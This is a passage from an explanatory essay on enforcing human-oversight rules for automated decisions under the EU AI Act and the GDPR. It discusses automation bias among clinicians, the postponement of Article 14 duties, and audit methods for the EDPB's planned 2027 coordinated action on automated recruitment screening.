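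Proving a breach of a vague duty is harder still. Bauer observes that Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to be *able* to override a system, but a regulator can mostly see only procedure, such as who was assigned and what training they had. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5 per cent were attributed to automation bias. A regulator who checked only the clinicians' qualifications would have had little warning of these errors.

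There is no record yet of how well regulators can enforce Article 14 in areas such as credit and recruitment. According to Bauer, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the article's duties in those areas to 2 December 2027. The Uber fine therefore has no equivalent under a law that varies the strength of oversight, but the lack of one does not show whether such a law would work.

### The joint action on recruitment in 2027

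European authorities can soon gather better evidence under the existing test. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its sixth coordinated enforcement action. National authorities that choose to join will examine candidate-screening tools during 2027. They will look at the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and at candidates' right of access to their data.

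Combining the two rights is sensible because candidates need information to tell whether they have a complaint. PPC Land reports a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, so an authority that waits for complaints will miss many cases.

The authorities have not announced their methods. Privacy Track expects that they may use a questionnaire or an audit guide, and that some countries will only gather facts while others open investigations. A questionnaire alone would probably reveal only how employers describe their own reviewers. The ICO's recruitment study found that many employers do not acknowledge making automated decisions, and these employers would probably report meaningful human involvement.

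The authorities could instead ask each employer for the records of 100 randomly chosen rejections, including how long someone spent on each and which documents they opened. If nobody had opened 70 of the applications, the employer could hardly claim that a person had considered them. Sampling rejections matters because managers tend to concentrate on the people they may hire. For employers whose records look better, the authorities could plant test applications and measure how many errors the recruiters catch. Using the same method in several countries would also give regulators comparable figures on weak review, which neither the Uber fine nor the New York studies provide.
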